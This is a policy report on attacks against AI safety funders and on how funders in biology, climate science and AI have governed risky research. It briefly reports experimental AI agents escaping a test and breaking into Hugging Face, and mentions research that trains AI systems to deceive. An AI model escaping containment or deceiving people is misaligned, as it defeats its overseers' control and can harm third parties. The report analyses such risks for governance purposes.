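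In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

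A month later, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruists, as Roytburg recounts in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in funding from a few donors for work on the danger that AI might destroy humanity. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

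The poll does not show that the money caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and economies. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, much of the distrust is about dangers these donors did little to publicise.

The administration's own campaign followed a run of alarming news about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that reached 173 million views. A week later the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Trump said the idea that AI might take over was a hoax (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's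 new AI bogeyman*, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy.

In the memo about shrimp, an outside political adviser to Trump claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, but did not connect his fraud to the other complaints. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, the movement's opponents could still use the crimes of one of its biggest donors against people who had no part in those crimes.

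Other critics extended the attack to organisations that test AI systems. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared people in AI safety to those who had policed speech on social media. It criticised METR, which evaluates AI models, partly because METR's chief executive had supported open borders and because METR worked with RAND. If officials accept such reasoning, an evaluator can lose their trust even if no one finds an error in its tests.

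The most detailed argument that coordination occurred is Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), in the Stanford Review, a student publication. Wang traced donations, past jobs and shared funders behind an open letter in which about 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had helped organise the letter, and one disclosed support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang inferred a premeditated effort to exploit the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation.

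The funding shows that some of these people had money and friends in common, but organisations that share a concern often do, whether or not anyone directs them. Wang linked one leader, Steven Adler, to Anthropic through political donations. Adler is also the researcher who said that many colleagues considered Anthropic the company most likely to kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign on the company's behalf.

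Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was worried about AI long before joining the industry and resigned with the help of an organised network. He accepts that Coxon's fears were sincere. Coxon could have been sincere and still had help with publicity, and a lawmaker can't tell from either whether his warning is correct.

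### The accusation that funders are too close to AI companies

Critics on the other side think safety funders do too little to stop the AI industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), Gyauch-Lewis claims that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch argues that ideas about superintelligence get a disproportionate share of resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

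The funders do have ties to the AI industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance sat on the company's board. Future funding may depend on the industry even more. Berger told Semafor that new donors could give about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares as planned and the donors spent 10% of their assets annually. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) also links future funding to these listings. A law that slowed AI could reduce the value of those shares, and so reduce the money available to the groups calling for the law.

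Berger denies that his organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz, despite his investment, wants AI companies to slow down. Open Philanthropy's governance staff have said that groups they direct money to regularly support policies that nearly all leading AI companies oppose.

Sacks and Williams could both be partly right. Funders might support rules strict enough to burden start-ups but too weak to stop Anthropic. One could test this by listing the bills that the leading companies opposed and counting how many of the funders' grantees supported them. That would be better evidence than a map of who has worked with whom.

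### Who spread the attacks

The opponents of regulation also had rich backers. In August 2025, before Sacks made either accusation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws (*OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, 2025). The money would go through a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. The committee planned to support politicians friendly to AI and follow Sacks's approach to regulation.

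Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts on X, collected with AI tools, into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had existed for some time but rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. The accounts that spread them most included those of the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and two political groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

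Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as company hype. His figures show that industry-linked groups amplified the attacks, but not how much of the wider public's criticism came from the industry, because he searched for accounts that were already making these attacks. Some of those groups may have believed what they posted, just as a safety group can take a donor's money and sincerely fear AI.

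Large totals need similar care. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* is an advocacy report against what it calls the "EA network". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about the report, according to which the network had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. That sum would measure AI lobbying only if it excluded other causes. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

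### Whether the backlash changed anything

So far there is no clear public case of a bill failing, or an official losing a post, because a safety funder had paid for policy work. The legislative record is mostly evidence against such a backlash. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, a Democratic congressman introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and a Republican introduced an amended FRONTIER Act. Both bills came before the September attacks, so they show only that three years of accusations had not stopped either party from proposing AI laws. The Bull Moose Project itself complains that bills modelled on California's AI safety law were spreading to Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee.

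The fellowships also survived. Open Philanthropy no longer runs its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, but it had planned from the start to hand the programme to Horizon. A second funder, Founders Pledge, now recommends the programme. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed a placement stayed in policy or public service, and that Horizon could expand with more money.

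Anthropic fared worse. According to the Bull Moose Project, Trump barred it from all federal agencies and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. But Anthropic is a company with its own quarrels with the government, so it would be hard to blame any particular grant for this treatment. Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military, and a senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against Trump meeting Anthropic's chief executive because the executive was "a little too weird".

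Johnston thinks the attacks are working in many ways, because politicians and the White House have adopted their arguments. Forlini, in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), reports a fear that the attacks could destroy the agreement forming between the parties. Those are reasons to expect harm later. A bill can also fail because no sponsor comes forward, and outsiders would not hear about it.

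Public concern about AI was high throughout. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks anti-AI feeling grew after the administration's campaign began. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than over the previous year. Given these results, the attacks probably didn't reassure people quickly. But the results can't show that the attacks backfired, because Coxon's resignation and the news coverage that followed came at the same time.

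People who fear AI don't necessarily trust the groups that warn about it. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to inspire effective altruism, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) that most people who know its principles support it. But people who learn its principles may be unusually sympathetic. Officials can also stop trusting these groups even as voters grow more worried about AI.

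The hardest thing to estimate is how much opposition would have arisen without the grants. Suppose that without funded policy work, a safety bill has a 20% chance of passing Congress and the president would then have a 50% chance of signing it, so it has a 10% chance of becoming law. If funded work doubles the chance of passage to 40% but provokes a backlash that cuts the chance of a signature to 30%, the bill has a 12% chance of becoming law, so the funding helps. If the backlash cuts the chance of a signature below 25%, the funding does harm.

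Now suppose the president would have turned against the bill anyway, so that the chance of a signature is 30% with or without the grants. Without them, the bill would have had a 6% chance of becoming law, and the funding doubled that chance. The backlash therefore counts heavily against the grants only if they caused it.

Some of the opposition clearly had other causes. Sacks had long wanted little regulation, and the administration argued that caution would let China win the AI race. Forlini adds that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt a stock market buoyed by AI companies. The attacks also increased after a resignation, without a new grant to trigger them. But critics drew much of their material from funding ties, and if Goertzel is right about Coxon's support, the funded network may have helped cause the event that set off the attacks. It would help to compare groups that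 made the same arguments with and without money from safety funders. If officials treated both equally badly, the money was probably not the main problem.

### What funders have done and what it costs them

Funders can disclose what they pay for. Open Philanthropy published the names and placements of its first 15 fellows, but its spokesman would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon since the first grant. Critics can use what funders disclose. Wang relied on lists of supporters that nonprofits had published themselves, and would have found less about a secretive donor. But a failed attempt at secrecy looks worse than disclosure, as the RAND researcher's request to keep his proposal offline showed. Robinson told AFP, in an article eNCA published, that the recent scrutiny is a chance to explain the movement better. But the movement has no leader to do that, and nobody can stop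 one member's odd remark from becoming the focus of press coverage.

Supporting groups across parties could make a change of government less damaging. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's American AI policy grants went to nonpartisan or bipartisan work, though its staff acknowledged that most people in the field were personally left of centre. The staff said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative AI policy groups, but that after years of searching they had found only a few proposals good enough to support. To fund more, they would have to accept weaker projects or spend longer helping new ones start. A conservative group might also lose its audience's trust once people learned who funded it.

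A funder can avoid political grants and pay only for research and training. Open Philanthropy put most of its AI money into building expertise and basic knowledge. But without political grants, there may be nobody to turn useful proposals into bills or argue for them, while opponents spend $100 million on elections. Avoiding these grants also protects against backlash less than it seems to, because critics have attacked RAND, Georgetown and METR, which mainly do research and testing.

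Other donors can sometimes pay for work that would be awkward for a dominant funder. Open Philanthropy has suggested grants for more than 20 other philanthropists to make, partly because Good Ventures prefers not to fund some conservative advocacy. Open Philanthropy also thinks local donors are better suited to fund some policy groups outside the United States. The philanthropists it advises decline most of its recommendations, so good projects may be delayed or go unfunded. Using an intermediary can also look like an attempt to hide the source of the money. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, told Politico that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask who was behind the fellows. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon was independent and that it had no active role in choosing or placing them.

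In October 2026 Coefficient Giving responded more directly to the charge of financial interest by promising to donate any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the companies it funds. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". The drawback is that profits from a successful safety company will pay for malaria nets instead of more safety work. The promise also does not cover the shares that Coefficient Giving's future donors own in Anthropic and OpenAI.

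## What research funders outside AI did about catastrophic risk

Public agencies, foundations and companies paid for dangerous research in biology and climate science long before anyone made grants for AI safety. Sometimes a single funder stopped a project. Other projects went ahead because someone else was willing to pay, or because nobody with the power to refuse looked at them in time.

### Recombinant DNA

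In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried it most, such as those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Some of the committee's members had wanted to do this work themselves. The committee couldn't force anyone to stop, but scientists appear to have kept to the moratorium.

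The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines.

NIH had leverage over laboratories that wanted its money. It still makes following the guidelines a condition of its awards, for both the institution and the scientist who holds the grant (NIH, 2026). Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though many chose to comply.

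The feared epidemics never happened. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, and within a few years companies were selling insulin made by altered bacteria. We can't tell whether the moratorium prevented a disaster, because the danger may have been small all along. But it delayed research only briefly, since the Asilomar meeting came just seven months after Berg's letter. The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years, and in *Request for Comment* (2026) NIH proposed replacing them with rules covering all biohazards.

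### The bird flu studies of 2011

Berg's committee warned of the risks before most of the worrying experiments took place, but the warnings about bird flu came after the experiments. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

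NIH had funded both studies. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, it had raised its flu research budget from $196 million to $261 million in a single year because of concern about how such viruses adapt and spread. Everyone who approved the two studies understood that they were meant to address that concern. NIH has defended such experiments as crucial for staying ahead of viruses that are evolving anyway.

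NIH had no way to decide whether some results were too dangerous to seek. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on creating viruses that could cause a pandemic. A federal advisory board first asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the results of two flu studies. In March 2012 it changed its mind and supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The board had no legal power over either journal, and by then the viruses already existed. In January, 39 flu researchers had agreed to a 60-day pause in this research, which they extended to about a year.

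In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, set seven conditions for funding similar H5N1 research and required approval from officials above the funding agency. Epstein considers the first condition the most important: researchers could create a virus only if it could also evolve naturally. Creating a virus that would probably never appear outside the laboratory risks its escape and offers almost no protection, because the research itself is the only likely source of an outbreak.

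### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Accidents at government laboratories led to the next intervention. In 2014 the laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

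The government had less control over work it had already funded. According to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, projects under contract had to stop, but scientists with grants were only asked to pause. Officials told the advisory board that they expected the pause to affect about 18 projects, according to the minutes in NSABB (2014). NIH's director later put the figure at 21, of which ten received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

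Scientists disagreed about what the government should do with the time. The Cambridge Working Group, formed after the accidents, wanted nobody to create new pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer experiments. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the results of such research are often unexpected, so nobody can weigh its risks and benefits accurately. Scientists for Science was probably right that this is difficult, but if nobody can estimate the benefits, it is hard to see how a funder could know that they justify a risk of starting a pandemic.

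The government held two symposia, commissioned a risk-benefit analysis and asked its advisory board for recommendations. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a new review process.

### What the reviewers saw

The new process covered any research expected to produce an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that had been made more contagious or deadlier and was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. A group at the health department then assessed it against eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

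The group reviewed only four projects, as ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* reports.

| Year of referral | Projects | Decision on the enhanced-pathogen work | What NIH then funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | Accepted with changes | Both projects |
| 2019 | 1 | Refused | Only the other parts of the project |
| 2024 | 1 | Refused | Nothing |

The reviewers refused half the projects, which suggests that they were willing to say no. It is more troubling that there were only four reviews in seven years, a total that Epstein writes surprised the people who had helped to design the policy. In a survey of biosafety staff at research institutions, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers.

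The reviewers could consider only projects that a funding agency referred to them, and the agency had usually already decided that it liked the project. If an agency refers one risky project in ten and the reviewers refuse half of those, the process stops 5% of risky projects. If the reviewers refused everything referred to them, it would stop 10%. If the agency instead referred every risky project and the reviewers still refused half, it would stop 50%.

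NIH also tried setting a limit at which a project had to stop. It funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later review process applied, but told the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. It relied on EcoHealth to report when this happened, and could not easily inspect the laboratory, which was on another continent. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that crossed the limit, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin.

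The public benefits of this research remain uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found that experts disagreed about how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments, but broadly agreed about the risks. The health department, it concluded, told the public too little about how it assessed those risks.

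### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a wider policy. Epstein points out that it dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. On 5 May 2025, around the time the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, and to write stricter rules.

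The following month NIH ended its support for such research in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest. By July it had suspended more than 40 awards, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden global disaster that the order was meant to prevent.

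The White House missed its 2025 deadline for the replacement rules. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss it. The rules appeared on 20 July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for research likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more contagious or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. If a project might fall under the ban, a single independent board must examine it and advise the agency before the agency can fund it.

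The policy addresses two weaknesses of the old process. First, scientists must state in writing whether each proposal could be dangerous, and the board may audit up to 25% of the proposals declared safe. If the board audits that many at random, it has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4) of examining at least one of four projects that an institution wrongly cleared. Second, a scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

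The policy mostly does not cover private funders. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all the dangerous research they pay for. For now, any university with federal life-science money must report each year on dangerous research it does with money from other sources. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and are warned that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal money later. The policy also leaves out purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part.

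Scientists on both sides have criticised the wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight and thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage research on infectious disease in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that research that followed every existing rule now counts as dangerous.

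NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspended projects would stay paused until it issued its own instructions. CIDRAP expected those instructions in mid-November, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In September, Huxiu put the number of projects still waiting at 40. The pause that began for them in 2025 had by then lasted more than a year, about twice as long as the one Berg's committee began.

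### Horsepox

None of these rules applied to the Canadian scientists who recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Tonix, a small American company, paid for the work. Its chief executive, Seth Lederman, believed that the first smallpox vaccine had come from horsepox and hoped to develop a safer modern one (KPBS 2018). The virologist David Evans led the research at the University of Alberta. It reportedly cost about $100,000, which many companies and individual donors could afford.

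Horsepox does not make people ill, but the knowledge used to synthesize it could help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans told Canadian regulators about the project, but a World Health Organization committee later suggested that the regulators might not have appreciated its significance. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argues that the work crossed a red line in biosecurity.

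Most outside experts could object only after the virus existed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected his paper before a third published it in January 2018. The rejections delayed publication but could not prevent it, because Evans needed only one journal to accept the paper.

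Gregory Lewis, in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The publication fits the model well, since nobody can take it back. The funding fits less well because Tonix stood to profit from a vaccine, and the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. It is also unclear how many other laboratories or sponsors had thought of the project and held back because of the danger.

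Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, wrote that their result showed that synthetic biology could probably produce any virus. This claim could support either side of the debate, because the paper added little to the danger if other experts already knew this, but gave them new information if they did not. By early 2020 Tonix had announced the synthesis of another virus from the same family, and Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, complained that hardly anyone seemed to care.

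*Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses the horsepox case to argue that oversight should extend to private research. The 2026 policy would still not cover a Canadian laboratory with an American corporate sponsor, unless the laboratory also wanted US federal money.

### The search for unknown viruses

A funder that pays for a whole programme can end it. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to collect unknown viruses from wild animals and identify those that might infect people. Washington State University was to lead the work with partner countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

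Supporters hoped that early knowledge of dangerous viruses would help countries prepare vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Critics, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, warned that a public list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would also help anyone who wanted to start one. Field workers might also catch a virus while collecting samples. The benefit depended on governments and companies acting on the list before an outbreak, which they had seldom done, while a single malicious reader could cause the harm.

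In September 2023 the BMJ reported that USAID had quietly ended the programme after concerns about safety from inside and outside the government. USAID's withdrawal was enough to stop the work, since no other funder took over a project of that size. Ending it early also avoided most of the harm that critics feared, because the programme had not yet produced its list. But USAID explained its decision only briefly, so other funders who receive similar proposals can't tell whether it came to agree with the critics or had better uses for the money.

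### Mirror life

Scientists asked funders to act on mirror life before the dangerous work was possible. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

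In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for an end to efforts to create mirror bacteria, unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They asked funders to make clear that they would not support this work. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells themselves before changing their minds. The group thought that success was at least ten years away. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

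The US government has since agreed, and its July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy covers NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Foundations, companies and other governments would have to make their own commitments. According to Huxiu, no government has passed a law against the research, and scientists still disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

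An agreement was easier to reach here than it would be in most fields because no company sells mirror bacteria, few careers depend on them, and much of the useful research can continue without them. The agreement will face its first serious test when the work gets cheap enough for a single private sponsor to fund, as the horsepox work was.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It might reduce the damage from climate change, but it could also alter rainfall or weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated the curse with a hypothetical case in which 19 countries decide against solar geoengineering and the twentieth goes ahead.

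Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of powder, far too little to affect the climate, and measure how it behaved. The donors to Harvard's geoengineering programme included Bill Gates and Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, objected, mainly because they feared where the research would lead. Harvard's outside advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public, and the test did not take place. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

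Private companies did not wait for such committees. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which then said it would ban such experiments. The company sells "cooling credits" to fund more releases, which have so far been too small to affect the climate noticeably. Stardust, an Israeli-American company with larger ambitions, raised $60 million from investors in 2025. SCoPEx, an open project with outside advisers, stopped while companies with less oversight carried on. Harvard's caution was not to blame, since both companies had their own reasons to proceed. But ending SCoPEx did little to prevent outdoor geoengineering, and it removed a source of public evidence about the risks.

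The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to fund outdoor tests under strict conditions. In May 2025 it announced about £57 million for 21 projects, five of which might include outdoor experiments. Researchers must first show that models or indoor tests cannot provide the same information. Any outdoor test must be small, short and reversible, and must release nothing toxic. Before it begins, researchers must publish an environmental assessment and consult people nearby. An independent committee oversees the programme. ARIA can therefore pay for the safe early work without committing itself to the rest. The conditions cannot settle the Saami Council's objection, which concerned what successful tests would encourage other people to do.

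### Which tools carry over to AI grants

| Tool | Strongest example | Weakness that another case exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975 | The 2025 suspension also caught tuberculosis research |
| Outside review | Refusal of two enhanced-pathogen proposals | Agencies referred only four projects in seven years |
| Agreement among funders | The US refusal to fund mirror organisms | A private sponsor can ignore it, as with horsepox |
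| Staged funding | ARIA's conditions for outdoor tests | NIH relied on EcoHealth to report its own breach |

Outside review is the easiest of these practices to apply to AI. For example, some safety researchers train AI systems to deceive people so that they can learn to detect deception. A funder considering such a grant could send the proposal to reviewers who have no stake in it and promise not to fund it if they reject it. The funder could also borrow the test Epstein values most and ask whether the dangerous system is likely to appear anyway. If it is, studying it early may help people prepare, but otherwise the grant may create the only example. The history of the pathogen reviews also suggests that a grantmaker who likes a project should not decide whether it needs review. A foundation could have outsiders check a random sample of the grants its staff consider harmless.

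Staged funding suits AI research when the danger comes late in a project, often when the results are published. A donor could pay for a study of how AI might help someone attack computer systems, then decide separately who should see the results. Someone other than the grantee should check whether the project has reached the agreed limit. Staged funding is much less effective for a large gift to an AI developer, because the first payment may already have helped it hire staff or attract investors.

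A funder that supports most of a small field can easily pause work in it, since few researchers can find money elsewhere. The cases suggest that a pause should cover only a precisely described kind of work, and that the funder should say in advance what would end it. Berg's committee did both reasonably well. A funder that paused everything connected with "dangerous AI capabilities" would probably stop many of the tests used to warn people about those capabilities, much as the 2025 order stopped research on a treatable disease.

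Agreements among AI funders not to fund certain work could work for a few narrow projects that nobody yet profits from, such as publishing instructions for disabling a model's safeguards. Funders would have to start early, as with mirror life. They could hardly make a similar agreement about building more capable AI in general, because large companies already do that for profit.

That difference limits all four tools. NIH can enforce its rules because a university that breaks them can lose money for its other research. A private AI donor can usually withhold only its own grant, and the applicant may find another donor with fewer conditions. Even NIH had no leverage over Tonix. Governments, unlike foundations, could close some of these gaps by law.

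The leading AI companies depend on grants even less than Tonix did. A company with investors as large as Microsoft has little reason to accept a donor's conditions or to pause when a donor asks. The tools are more useful for grants to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, who often have few other sources of money. A donor to an AI company has the most influence before it first agrees to pay, and may have very little once commercial investors arrive.

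## How AI safety funders consult and share information

When a donor turns down a small nonprofit or an independent researcher, the project stops only if everyone else declines too. Other donors can learn from the refusal only if they hear about it. AI safety funders have several ways to compare opinions. Most allow someone who expects harm to warn the others, but very few allow that person to stop the grant.

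### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators, called recommenders, proposed grants worth about $34 million that year.

1. Organisations apply. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* guarantees consideration only to those that first receive a "speculation grant", a quick payment approved by one of a group of individual grantors.
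2. Each recommender draws a value curve for an application, showing how much good each extra dollar would do. In 2021 recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
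5. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever application he or she now values most.
6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The fund explained in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) that this design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. More than a third of the grants on the 2025 list had the support of only one of the three groups of recommenders. The list shows a zero for the other two groups whether they thought a project was harmful, thought it was merely unpromising, or preferred to spend their money elsewhere.

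A recommender who expects harm can say so in the discussions but cannot stop the grant. In 2019 any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but Tallinn could still make the grant. The recommenders in a 2021 round unanimously gave up that veto, because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to approve of every grant on the list. They still had an "ultimatum" as a last resort, but one of them doubted it would have worked. In practice, a worried recommender has to persuade the project's supporters or Tallinn.

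The same recommender suggested letting people enter negative values and showing these to everyone. The fund has since added a simulated recommender, which averages everyone's curves and accounted for about a tenth of the 2025 total. Negative values would affect this average. Suppose one of six recommenders thinks a project does 10 units of good per dollar, and the other five think it does 4 units of harm. The average is −1.7. But if the five can't enter values below zero, the average is +1.7, and the simulated recommender may recommend funding the project.

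Recommenders also have little time to notice dangers. In 2026 the fund asked them to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, and suggested they spend 30 hours doing so. That allows nine minutes per proposal, or 36 minutes for each of the 50 if they ignored the rest. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of that year's recommenders, adds that recommenders usually lack the information professional grantmakers have about applicants, and that nobody follows an applicant from year to year. The fund's operators replied that recommenders divided the detailed evaluations among themselves.

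### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the S-process to many funders. Habryka had helped develop the original S-process. He expected the platform's first round, which has now finished, to distribute about $20 million. Each evaluator submits a "funding order", a list of what they would fund first, second and so on. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. Before committing money, funders can read every application and almost every evaluation, and simulate where their money would go.

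Funders who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another is giving away $2 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000, with the larger funder paying about $83,000 and the smaller one about $17,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

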